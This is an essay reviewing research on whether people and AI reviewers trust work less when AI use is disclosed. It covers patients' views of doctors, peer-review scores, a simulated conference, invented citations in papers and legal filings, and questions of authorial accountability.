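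These discussions took place in October and November 2022, just before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and were about devices such as a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs. Patients may feel differently about a doctor who types their symptoms into a chatbot. Some participants also said they judged their doctor on years of personal contact. The advertisements and the German consultations featured unfamiliar doctors, so those experiments may overstate how much trust an established family doctor would lose.

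Patients with a serious illness were more divided. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, asked 51 Belgian men with prostate cancer whether they were willing to have AI used in their diagnosis. Twenty-three were willing, 23 were uncertain and five were unwilling. In interviews, patients accepted AI as a tool but insisted that a doctor remain answerable for the result. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." Among those who were uncertain or unwilling, the most common strong concern was losing human contact with the doctor.

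Patients may also trust doctors more when they consult AI themselves. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) surveyed 546 adults in China who had used generative AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a doctor within the previous six months. People who said that AI had supported their doctors' diagnoses, or had helped them understand those diagnoses, tended to trust doctors more. The associations were modest, and people who already trust doctors may be quicker to notice when AI agrees with them. The findings also don't cover doctors who use AI themselves. Still, they are evidence against the fear that patients who use chatbots will stop believing their doctors.

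### Believing the text and doubting its author

People may trust experts less for using AI, but they don't necessarily find a message less persuasive when it is labeled as AI-written. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-debated policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

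The messages moved support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Messages labeled as AI-written moved people about one point less than those labeled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Messages with the AI label and those with no label had practically the same effect, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that the AI label reduced the effect by more than about 1.7 points. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so these results aren't due to people ignoring or doubting the labels.

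The label was flattering, and Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which few people had strong views. More importantly, there was no particular person whom participants might have expected to write the message, so they could accept its arguments without being asked to respect anyone for them.

Other labels have lowered belief. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling an AI-generated image reduced people's belief in the claim it implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for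 Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found that AI and human communicators were equally able to change people's perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, and that AI was less effective only at changing people's intentions.

AI use probably affects trust in images and arguments differently because they persuade in different ways. A photograph of a flood is evidence of a flood because someone had to be there to take it. If AI made the picture, there may have been no flood. An argument for paying student athletes gives reasons that a reader can weigh, and those reasons are just as good if AI wrote them. In Hardwig's terms, the reader of a good argument gains some of the reasons for its conclusion and no longer depends entirely on the author having them.

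Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated people's opinion of a text from their reaction to its source. In late 2023 they asked 1,455 people, nearly all of them current or past patients of Duke University's health system, to rate replies to a patient's message about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or an LLM wrote each reply. Regardless of who wrote it, the reply carried a label naming a human author, a label naming AI, or no label.

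Participants preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. They rated these replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But they were 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI than when it named a human, and this drop did not depend significantly on who had written the reply or how serious the problem was. If the two effects add up, an AI reply labeled as AI would still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a doctor's own reply labeled as human.

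People may judge a doctor's reply differently from the doctor. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Rae (2024), readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when its creator was labelled as an AI user, but thought the creator was less qualified and had put in less effort.

These readers' reactions were consistent. A patient might get a clear explanation of a blood test from a family doctor, then learn that an LLM wrote it. If the explanation still makes sense and agrees with everything else the patient has read, the patient has little new reason to doubt it. But it is now much weaker evidence that the doctor understood the test and spent time on the reply.

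The age differences also suggest that people judge texts and their authors separately. Younger people judged doctors who used AI, and research that involved it, more harshly. But in the policy experiment, older people responded worse to the AI label. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents for clinical trials, also reports that older respondents had less trust in documents that AI had written without human involvement. Perhaps younger people are happy to read what AI writes but see little reason to admire, or pay, a professional for passing it on. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

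People can judge the work separately from its author only if they can assess it without relying on that person. A patient can follow an explanation of a blood test, but few patients can read a retinal scan, so a patient who loses confidence in the eye doctor has little other reason to trust the diagnosis. In Niszczota and Conway's study, the people who rated the senior researcher saw only a description of who had done what, and no results. Their trust in the researcher and their expectations of the research fell together.

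People also often have to choose an expert before they see any work. A voter asked about research funding has not read the papers it will pay for, and a patient who passes over a doctor's advertisement because it mentions AI never learns how good the diagnosis would have been.

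## Do reviewers mark research down because AI helped produce it?

In *peer review*, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They can judge the quality of the work better than a patient choosing a doctor can, because they have the work in front of them and are trained to assess it. Many venues also hide the authors' names from reviewers, so if people penalise AI use mainly because they think less of the user, reviewers should penalise it less than colleagues and patients do. But more venues now require authors to say how they used AI, and this may lead reviewers to doubt results that they would otherwise have accepted.

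Nobody seems to have tested this directly on human reviewers. The closest evidence suggests that human reviewers give weak papers lower scores when the prose shows signs of LLM use, and that AI reviewers mark a paper down only when AI did much of the research.

### Judging abstracts

Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 readers with machine-learning expertise to rate the abstracts of research papers from −2 to +2. The papers predated ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote the original abstracts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM, produced two more versions of each abstract, one by rewriting the original and one from the rest of the paper. Some readers knew which version they were rating, and the others had to guess.

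| Abstract | Trust, readers guessing | Trust, readers informed | Clarity, readers guessing | Clarity, readers informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Edited by the LLM | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Written by the LLM | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Informed readers rated all three kinds higher than guessing readers did, on these two measures and three others. When they saw the three versions side by side, 55% preferred the LLM-edited one.

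However, trust in the LLM-written abstracts barely rose. Readers who had to guess who wrote the abstracts trusted these slightly more than the human-written ones, while readers who were told trusted them less. That reversal may reflect a small penalty for LLM authorship, but with so few readers it could easily be chance.

The guessing readers are also an odd comparison group because they had to say how likely it was that an LLM had been involved, and many of them looked for stylistic clues instead of weighing the content. They identified the right version in 35 of 98 attempts, about the rate expected by chance. They gave their lowest ratings to abstracts they believed an LLM had edited, the kind that informed readers liked best. The belief did not necessarily cause the low ratings, since a reader who dislikes an abstract may blame an LLM for it. Still, the experiment compares disclosure with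 suspicion, whereas Schilke and Reimann, who found that disclosure lowered trust, compared it with saying nothing about AI. An ordinary reader of a paper with no AI-use statement may not be thinking about AI at all.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) studied accept-or-reject decisions rather than ratings in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They gave 297 people with some background in computer science three abstracts each to edit. Some people received the original abstracts of published papers, and others versions by OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o. About half of each group knew which kind they had. Each person earned an extra $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts. The 159 reviewers, most of them graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published original. An abstract was accepted if at least two of its three reviewers thought it was better than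 the original.

Edited human-written abstracts passed 73.0% of the time when the editors did not know the source and 73.6% when they did. Edited AI-written abstracts passed 70.6% and 77.3% of the time, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the increase for AI-written abstracts came fairly close (p = 0.08). If that increase is real, people edit AI text better when they know AI wrote it. Editors also changed slightly fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts when they knew the source.

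Hazra and colleagues hid the source of each abstract from the reviewers so that beliefs about AI wouldn't influence their decisions. The experiment therefore shows that an AI draft can be good enough once a person has revised it, but it can't show how reviewers would react if they knew AI was involved.

### Scores in real peer review

Decisions about whole papers have much larger consequences, and some conferences publish the scores behind them. Conferences are the main place to publish machine learning research, and one of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), also publishes its rejected papers and their reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used these records in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* to compare papers with and without detectable LLM text.

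Sharma and colleagues detect LLM use from word frequencies. Let P be the distribution of words in human-written abstracts and Q the distribution in LLM paraphrases of those abstracts. The method treats a paper as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, and finds the α that makes the paper's words most probable. They called a paper LLM-assisted if α was above 0.15. Only 3.3% of papers at ICLR 2025 met this threshold, although 81% of researchers in a survey they cite used LLMs somewhere in their work. Many of the papers they counted as human-written must therefore have had some AI help, so they are comparing papers with conspicuous LLM prose to all the rest.

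Across the 2024 and 2025 conferences, reviewers whose own reviews showed little sign of LLM use gave LLM-assisted papers an average of 4.15 out of 10 and other papers 5.12. The gap was almost the same, at 0.96 points, after adjusting for differences between research areas. But inexperienced authors may be more likely both to rely on an LLM and to write a weak paper, so the lower scores could accurately reflect the papers' quality.

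To account for quality, Sharma and colleagues picked one human review of each paper at random and used its score as a rough measure of how good the paper was. When that score was 3 or less, the other reviewers scored LLM-assisted papers about a point lower than the rest. When it was 8 or more, the gap was close to zero. The gap was also close to zero among accepted papers, which averaged 6.48 if they were LLM-assisted and 6.47 if they weren't.

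Sharma and colleagues conclude that human reviewers penalise weak LLM-assisted papers but show no bias against strong ones. The second conclusion is less secure, because a penalty would also affect which papers count as strong. If reviewers took a point off every LLM-assisted paper and the conference accepted papers scoring 6 or more, an LLM-assisted paper worth 6.5 would score 5.5 and be rejected. The LLM-assisted papers that were accepted would be better than their scores suggested. Their average score could match that of the other accepted papers even though reviewers had penalised every one of them. The same problem affects papers that received an 8, because the reviewer may have marked those down for LLM prose too.

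Among weak papers, a single score measures quality only crudely, so LLM-assisted papers with a 3 may have been worse than other papers with a 3. Authors who leave obvious LLM phrasing in a paper may also have been careless with the experiments. Reviewers who marked such papers down could have been reacting to the prose, those other faults or both.

A disclosure experiment would show reviewers the same paper with different statements about AI use. This comparison uses different papers, and AI use was not randomly assigned, so the two groups differ in their authors, topics and text. There is also no record of whether a reviewer noticed the LLM prose or had a statement about it to read.

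Evidence from outside computer science has the same limits. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, used an AI-text detector to score the abstracts of all 6,957 papers submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. They report that the journal rejected nearly all the submissions with mainly AI-generated writing, many before review. Researchers at institutions in non-English-speaking countries and newcomers to the journal were the most likely to use AI for writing, but it did not help them in review and may have hurt them.

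These editors might have rejected many of the heavily AI-generated papers even if they had never heard of LLMs. A selective journal rejects most papers, and these were harder to read. Submissions became much less readable after ChatGPT's release, by a standard formula based on word and sentence length, and heavily AI-generated papers accounted for nearly all of the decline in readability.

### Changing only the AI-use statement

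To separate the effect of disclosing AI help from the effect of the text, a study has to keep the paper the same and change only the disclosure. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI systems as the reviewers. AI systems already play a part in real decisions. In 2026, another large conference, AAAI, attached an AI-generated review to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers.

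From 2027, ICLR requires every paper to include a section on AI use. Leysen and colleagues drew 150 of the papers submitted for that year's conference and replaced only the text of this section. They wrote a statement for each of six levels of AI use:

- No AI: the authors used no generative AI.
- Writing help: they used it only to check grammar and polish the text.
- Code: it also wrote experimental code, which the authors reviewed and ran.
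- Research help: it commented on the methods, implemented them and helped interpret the results.
- Agent: it "planned and ran the experiments", analysed the results and drafted the paper, while the authors reviewed each step.
- AI author: it did everything, including coming up with the ideas.

They modelled the middle four on statements in real submissions. Of the 159 real statements they could classify, 61 described writing help and 24 described agent-like work. None said the authors had used no AI.

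Five of the six reviewers were LLMs: Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. All six filled in a form based on ICLR's, with possible ratings of 0 (strong reject), 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (strong accept). Each reviewer reviewed each of its versions twice, which showed how much its ratings varied when nothing had changed. The LLMs worked in two ways, giving a rating straight away or writing a review first. In all, Leysen and colleagues collected 23,652 reviews.

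The table shows how much the average rating differed from that under the "no AI" statement. It uses Jev's most likely rating and, for the LLMs, the ratings they gave straight away. Sonnet and Argon were not given the code and research-help versions to review, to save money.

| AI reviewer | Writing help | Code | Research help | Agent | AI author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
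| Haiku | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Sonnet | −0.05 | n/a | n/a | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Flash | +0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Pro | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Argon | −0.06 | n/a | n/a | −0.48 | −0.52 |

No reviewer significantly penalised writing help, code or research help. The margins of error rule out a penalty larger than about 0.2 points, a tenth of the distance between two neighbouring ratings, but a smaller one is possible. Jev, Sonnet and Argon significantly penalised the agent statement, while the drops for the other three reviewers were not significant. All six significantly penalised the AI author.

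Flash reacted by far the most strongly to the AI author. Its ratings of identical papers fell from about 8 (accept) to about 4 (borderline reject). When it wrote a review before giving its rating, the drop shrank from 4.12 points to 0.51. Most of the reviewers reacted less to the agent and AI-author statements when they wrote a review first, perhaps because the paper's content then counted for more. However, Pro's penalty for the AI author did not shrink.

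Leysen and colleagues used only one wording per level, so they can't tell which part of a statement lowered the ratings. Of the statements that describe AI use, only the AI-author one doesn't say that the authors take responsibility for the content. Some of the drop may therefore be a response to nobody being answerable for the paper, which also worried the Belgian cancer patients. The agent statement is plainer than most real ones, whose authors tend to say that AI "assisted" with experiments even when it may have run them. The name of the AI may matter too. When the statement named the agent as ChatGPT, every reviewer that saw this version penalized the paper more than when the agent was unnamed. None of the reviewers came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

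### From a lower rating to a rejection

A drop of 0.2 points could change whether a paper is accepted if the paper is close to the cut-off. To find out how often this would happen, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer rates all 150 papers and the organisers accept the top 27.4%, ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026.

The simulation starts with every paper carrying the "no AI" statement, and 41 are accepted. It then switches one accepted paper to the agent statement and leaves the others unchanged. That paper is rejected if its new rating puts it below the best of the rejected papers. The simulation repeats this for each accepted paper in turn. Some papers would fall below the line on a second reading even with the same statement, because AI reviewers are not perfectly consistent. Leysen and colleagues used the second "no AI" review of each paper to measure how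 often that happened, and subtracted it.

Disclosing the use of an agent led Jev to reject an extra 13% of the papers it otherwise accepted, Argon 16% and Sonnet 18%. When the LLMs wrote a review first, the figures fell to 8% for Argon and 10% for Sonnet, and Sonnet's was no longer statistically significant. Haiku, Flash and Pro rejected at most 4% more, which could be chance. Sonnet took off less than half as many points as Argon on average but rejected about as many papers, so the average penalty is evidently a poor guide to the number of rejections.

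How organisers read the ratings can matter even more. They can also average Jev's probabilities into a finer rating, such as 8.63. With these finer ratings, the agent statement lowered the scores of 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average, and disclosure made an extra 77% of accepted papers lose their place. Suppose the cut-off is 8.5 and four accepted papers have ratings of 8.6, 8.7, 8.8 and 8.9. A drop of 0.44 would put any of them below the cut-off. If the form allows only 8 or 10, the same small change in Jev's probabilities usually doesn't change the rating.

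These figures describe one honest author among 149 who report no AI use. If all the authors disclosed using an agent and lost the same number of points, nobody would lose a place. But the reviewers marked some papers down more than others, so some authors would probably still lose their places to others. Real conferences also combine several reviews with the judgement of a senior researcher, which may reduce the effect of any one reviewer's bias.

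### The missing test on human reviewers

Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had shown human reviewers the same paper with different AI-use statements and compared their ratings. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one. The experiment closest in scale took place at ICML, another machine-learning conference, and is described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Its organisers randomly varied whether reviewers could use LLMs, rather than what authors disclosed.

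People may not react as the AI reviewers did. Leysen and colleagues cite one study in which a line about AI help slightly lowered both people's and LLMs' ratings of a news article. But Schilke and Reimann's participants lost trust in people who had used AI only for proofreading, which none of the AI reviewers significantly penalised. Human reviewers might be more forgiving than those participants, because they can judge the paper itself, or they might be just as harsh.

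Existing records are unlikely to settle whether reviewers mark down AI-assisted research, because so few authors disclose using AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that only 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 American medical journals between September 2023 and May 2025 included a declaration of AI use. Authors who disclosed may have been unusually scrupulous or unusually heavy users, so we would learn little about the effect of disclosure by comparing their acceptance rates with everyone else's.

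A conference could test for a penalty by showing the AI-use statement to a random half of its reviewers. Review scores at ICLR have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so by a common rule of thumb, each half would need about 1,200 reviews for a good chance of detecting a penalty of 0.2 points. Testing agent-run research alone would take about 16,000 reviews in total if 15% of papers disclosed it, as in Leysen and colleagues' sample. ICLR collected more than 46,000 reviews in 2025, which would be enough for either test.

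Even that experiment would miss reviewers who respond by refusing to review. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (Hullman and Siddiq, 2026) is a public pledge to decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. Hullman and Siddiq argue that peer review assumes the authors chose each claim deliberately and are prepared to defend it, and that a reviewer has less reason to assume this when an LLM wrote the text. They don't regard AI prose as proof that the authors were uninvolved, and they oppose accepting or rejecting papers on that evidence alone. If many reviewers signed, papers with obvious LLM prose would go to those who mind it least, and their scores would make the profession look more tolerant than it is.

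## Is it reasonable to trust work less because AI was used?

Reviewers who decline papers with AI-sounding prose are guessing about the authors from the text. Engineers, doctors and patients who think less of someone for using AI are guessing too. That doesn't make them unreasonable, since people who cannot check everything have to rely on what is usually true. The main argument in their favour goes like this:

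1. Careless authors use AI more heavily than careful ones.
2. Readers cannot see directly how careful an author was.
3. Careless authors tend to produce worse work.
4. So a reader who learns that an author used AI should expect the work to be worse.

If the premises are true, AI use is some evidence of poor work. But it may be very weak evidence, and its strength can change even if nobody becomes more or less careful.

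### How much AI use tells a reader

In a hypothetical group of 400 authors, 100 are careless. At first, 60% of the careless authors and 20% of the careful ones use AI to draft their papers. Later, those rates rise to 95% and 90%.

| | Before AI spreads | After AI spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Careless authors who use AI | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Careful authors who use AI | 60 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
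| Careless share of AI users | 50% | 26% |
| Careless share of non-users | 14% | 14% |

A reader who knows nothing about an author should put the chance of carelessness at 25%. Early on, learning that the author used AI doubles it to 50%. After AI has spread, the same news raises it only to 26%. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, explains the difference:

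odds of carelessness afterwards = odds beforehand × (rate of AI use among careless authors ÷ rate among careful authors)

The odds start at 1 to 3. The early rates have a ratio of 60 to 20, or 3, which makes the odds even. The later rates have a ratio of 95 to 90, or about 1.06, which would leave the starting odds close to 1 to 3. Someone who formed a low opinion of AI users early on and never revised it would be far too suspicious later.

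Not using AI is as good a sign of care after AI spreads as it was before, because careful authors are still twice as likely as careless ones to abstain (80% against 40% before, 10% against 5% after). But after AI spreads, only 35 of the 400 authors abstain, and readers have to rely on those authors' own claims that they didn't use it.

AI use is so common among researchers that, on its own, it is weak evidence of carelessness. In a survey that Sharma and colleagues cite, 81% of researchers used LLMs somewhere in their work. If a quarter of researchers were careless and all of them used AI, they would still make up only 31% of users (25 ÷ 81). However, the 81% includes uses such as checking grammar. Far fewer authors let AI run the experiments and write the paper, so a reader could still learn a lot from knowing that someone did.

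### Do careless authors use AI more?

Invented references are an indirect sign of how much care an author took. An LLM can make up a plausible title, but an author who looks for the work will find that it doesn't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some references had always failed to match anything, for reasons such as formatting errors, so they counted only the increase since LLMs came into use. By August 2025, that increase amounted to 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

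Other counts of fabricated references are much lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, which works out to about one for every seven papers. An audit that Castellacci and colleagues cite found one per 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023. Both found a steep rise, but the true level is uncertain.

Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM use also had more invented references. But heavy AI users have more chances to cite an invented work, so they would do so more often even if they were as careful as everyone else. The finding is therefore not direct evidence that careless authors use AI more.

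The authors who cited invented works were also less experienced. On arXiv, the last author had published 62% fewer earlier papers than the last authors of comparable papers, and in PubMed Central 27% fewer. But newcomers may know too little of the literature to notice that a title is wrong. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1. Many authors seem to use mostly real references and miss a few bad ones, so dividing authors into careful and careless is too simple.

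AI may also make people less careful. An author who looks up every reference she finds herself may only skim a neat list from an LLM. AI-assisted work could then be worse even if careful and careless people adopted AI at the same rate. If AI does make its users careless, readers will be right to keep trusting their work less, however common AI becomes. But if careless people are just quicker to adopt AI, using it will no longer suggest carelessness once everyone else has adopted it. Zhao and colleagues' data cannot separate the two explanations.

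### What readers can still see

Before LLMs, readers could judge some of an author's care from the writing. Good prose worked as a signal in Spence's sense because capable people could produce it with less effort. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether good prose still works as a signal. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length, and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify LLM help. For preprints posted since 2023, they also recorded whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

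More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM help, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Review scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024 showed the same pattern.

The reversal comes from comparing LLM-assisted papers with one another, so it doesn't mean that they are worse on average. It may arise because careful authors simplify an LLM's prose and careless ones don't. If so, the warning sign is unedited AI prose rather than AI use, which would fit the low scores ICLR reviewers gave to papers with conspicuous LLM text. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causes, and their data predate the more capable models researchers use now.

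Kusumegi and colleagues also found that many people have a good reason to use AI, unrelated to carelessness. After researchers began using LLMs, output rose most among those with Asian names who worked in Asia, by 43% to 89% depending on the preprint server. It rose by 24% to 46% among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of writing in a second language.

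Suppose that among authors writing in a second language, 60% of the careless ones and 50% of the careful ones use AI. If a quarter of these authors are careless, then about 29% of those who use AI are careless. A reader who assumed that half of these AI users were careless, as in the first example, would be unfair to many careful authors.

Job applications have also lost much of their value as a signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers send a short proposal and name their price. They used an LLM to grade how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Employers were right to value tailoring, since workers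 who put more time into a proposal were more likely to complete the job.

After LLMs became common, employers paid much less for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones took less time to write. The employers' loss of trust was therefore reasonable. But they couldn't see who had used the tool, so people who still wrote their own proposals also got less credit for them.

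To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market with no informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform and also found that cover letters had become less informative, but found no evidence that wages or the rate of matches between employers and workers had changed. Both results can be true, because employers can fill as many jobs at the same pay and still choose less able people. Employers may also have turned to other evidence, such as a worker's reviews.

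Readers of research could also look for other evidence, such as whether the references exist, but journals often fail to catch even invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained.

### When someone does check

In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to check a filing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation to a nonexistent case. The database listed about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal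 filings* (2026).

New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026, falling from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third, though Charlotin may still find more from recent months. He largely credits better AI, but the improvement has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive ChatGPT models. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% in the earliest models to 1.2% in mid-2024, but rose again to 6.6% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so lawyers have more to check.

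More than half of the American entries involve people representing themselves, and judges often give them only a warning. Lawyers tend to face harsher consequences, but still usually avoid a heavy penalty. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment, which could include the other side's legal fees. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was just over $110,000.

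These numbers don't help much in judging whether a client should avoid a lawyer who uses AI, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. An invented citation is much stronger evidence about the lawyer who filed it. In the example of the 400 authors after AI has spread, if an invented citation appears in 10% of the AI-drafted papers by careless authors and 1% of those by careful ones, a reader who finds one should raise their estimate of the chance that the author is careless from 26% to 78%.

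Bryan Garner, a language columnist for the *ABA Journal*, thinks a lawyer who relies uncritically on made-up authority has given up exercising judgement, which is worse than being hasty. That is fair to a lawyer who never opened the cases, but some others who cited false cases had reason to think they were being careful. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that specialised legal research tools, some advertised as free of hallucinations, gave false answers to 17% to 33% of questions in one evaluation.

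Judges also consider how a lawyer responds after someone finds the error. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they corrected the filing. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, though he had to serve only 90 days.

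The consulting firm Deloitte had a similar problem with a report for the Australian government on the computer system that automates welfare penalties. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) says that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The report also cited research papers that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed the use of AI and said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

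Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance in a letter that its staff had used generative AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Staff had reviewed the results but missed some errors. In an apology the following month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens, whose senators had questioned officials about it.

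If Deloitte's account is right, the errors entered the report after the main analysis was complete, and the findings may well be sound. The employment department, which commissioned the report, stood by the findings. But most readers couldn't examine the welfare system's code. They could look up the references, and those turned out to be wrong. It was reasonable for them to put less trust in the parts they couldn't check, especially since the firm disclosed its AI use only after someone else found the mistakes.

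### The same work, marked down

Experiments that change only whether work is labelled as AI-assisted seem to show that people mark it down more than the evidence justifies. In Acar and colleagues' experiment, engineers thought less of a coder when told the coder had used AI, even though the code was identical. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that disclosing AI help lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale.

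People judged work by the effort behind it long before LLMs. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger and colleagues asked participants to rate a poem, a painting or a suit of armour. Those who believed the work had taken longer to make liked it more and thought it was better and worth more money. In the armour experiment, beliefs about effort made a bigger difference when quality was hard to judge.

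This is partly sensible. Effort often improves quality, and someone who cannot judge a suit of armour by looking at it should rely more on what they know about how it was made. Similarly, readers of a manuscript can assess the argument but not whether the author checked the data, so they may have good reason to trust the manuscript less after learning that AI helped, even though the text is the same. Experiments with identical work therefore show that the label lowered the ratings, but not that the raters were wrong to lower them. To show that, researchers would have to compare the drop in ratings with the actual difference in quality between AI-assisted and other work.

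Almog's freelancing experiment comes close to such a test. Evaluators stood to earn more from accurate workers and could see how accurate each one had been with the AI, yet they still marked workers down for using it. The accuracy figure should already have reflected any harm from carelessness, so the penalty is hard to justify as a prediction of quality.

How much readers discount AI-assisted work should depend on how much of it they can check. If a computer has checked a proof in Lean, for example, the author's carelessness cannot make the proof invalid.

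### Objections that do not depend on quality

People can object to AI use even when the work is excellent. An author who presents an LLM's analysis as her own deceives her readers whether or not the analysis is right. Accurate and complete disclosure answers this objection. Undisclosed AI use is not always deceptive, however. If readers assume that most authors use AI to correct their grammar, an author who doesn't mention it misleads almost nobody. But if they assume that a historian read the letters she describes, when an LLM read them for her, they have a false belief that she could have corrected.

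Other people worry that nobody is accountable for what AI writes. Mirończuk (2026) argues in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that authors can take responsibility for a claim only if they can understand, justify and defend it. Disclosure does not show that they can. If an author discloses that she used a model to suggest citations, for example, readers still don't know whether she understood the sources or relied on the model to pick out the important ones. In Mirończuk's view, gathering possible sources with AI can be routine if the author then judges each one herself. But if she bases her own judgement on the model's output, she has to evaluate that output in a way that suits the task, for example by testing code or checking sources.

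This standard could be impossible to meet. Many of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could not have defended every number in their paper. Mirończuk discusses Levy's argument that even human teams often have nobody who can answer for the whole paper. Mirończuk therefore requires authors to be able to defend only the claims in their own contribution, and they need not be able to produce the AI's result from scratch. On this view, a physicist may rely on a colleague's calculation because the colleague can defend it. If an LLM did the calculation, one of the human authors has to be able to defend it.

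Disclosing AI use can help readers decide what to ask an author, but they have to ask to find out whether the author can defend a claim. Readers of a journal article can't compel an answer, whereas a judge who finds a false citation can order the lawyer who signed the filing to explain it, whether or not the lawyer disclosed any use of AI.

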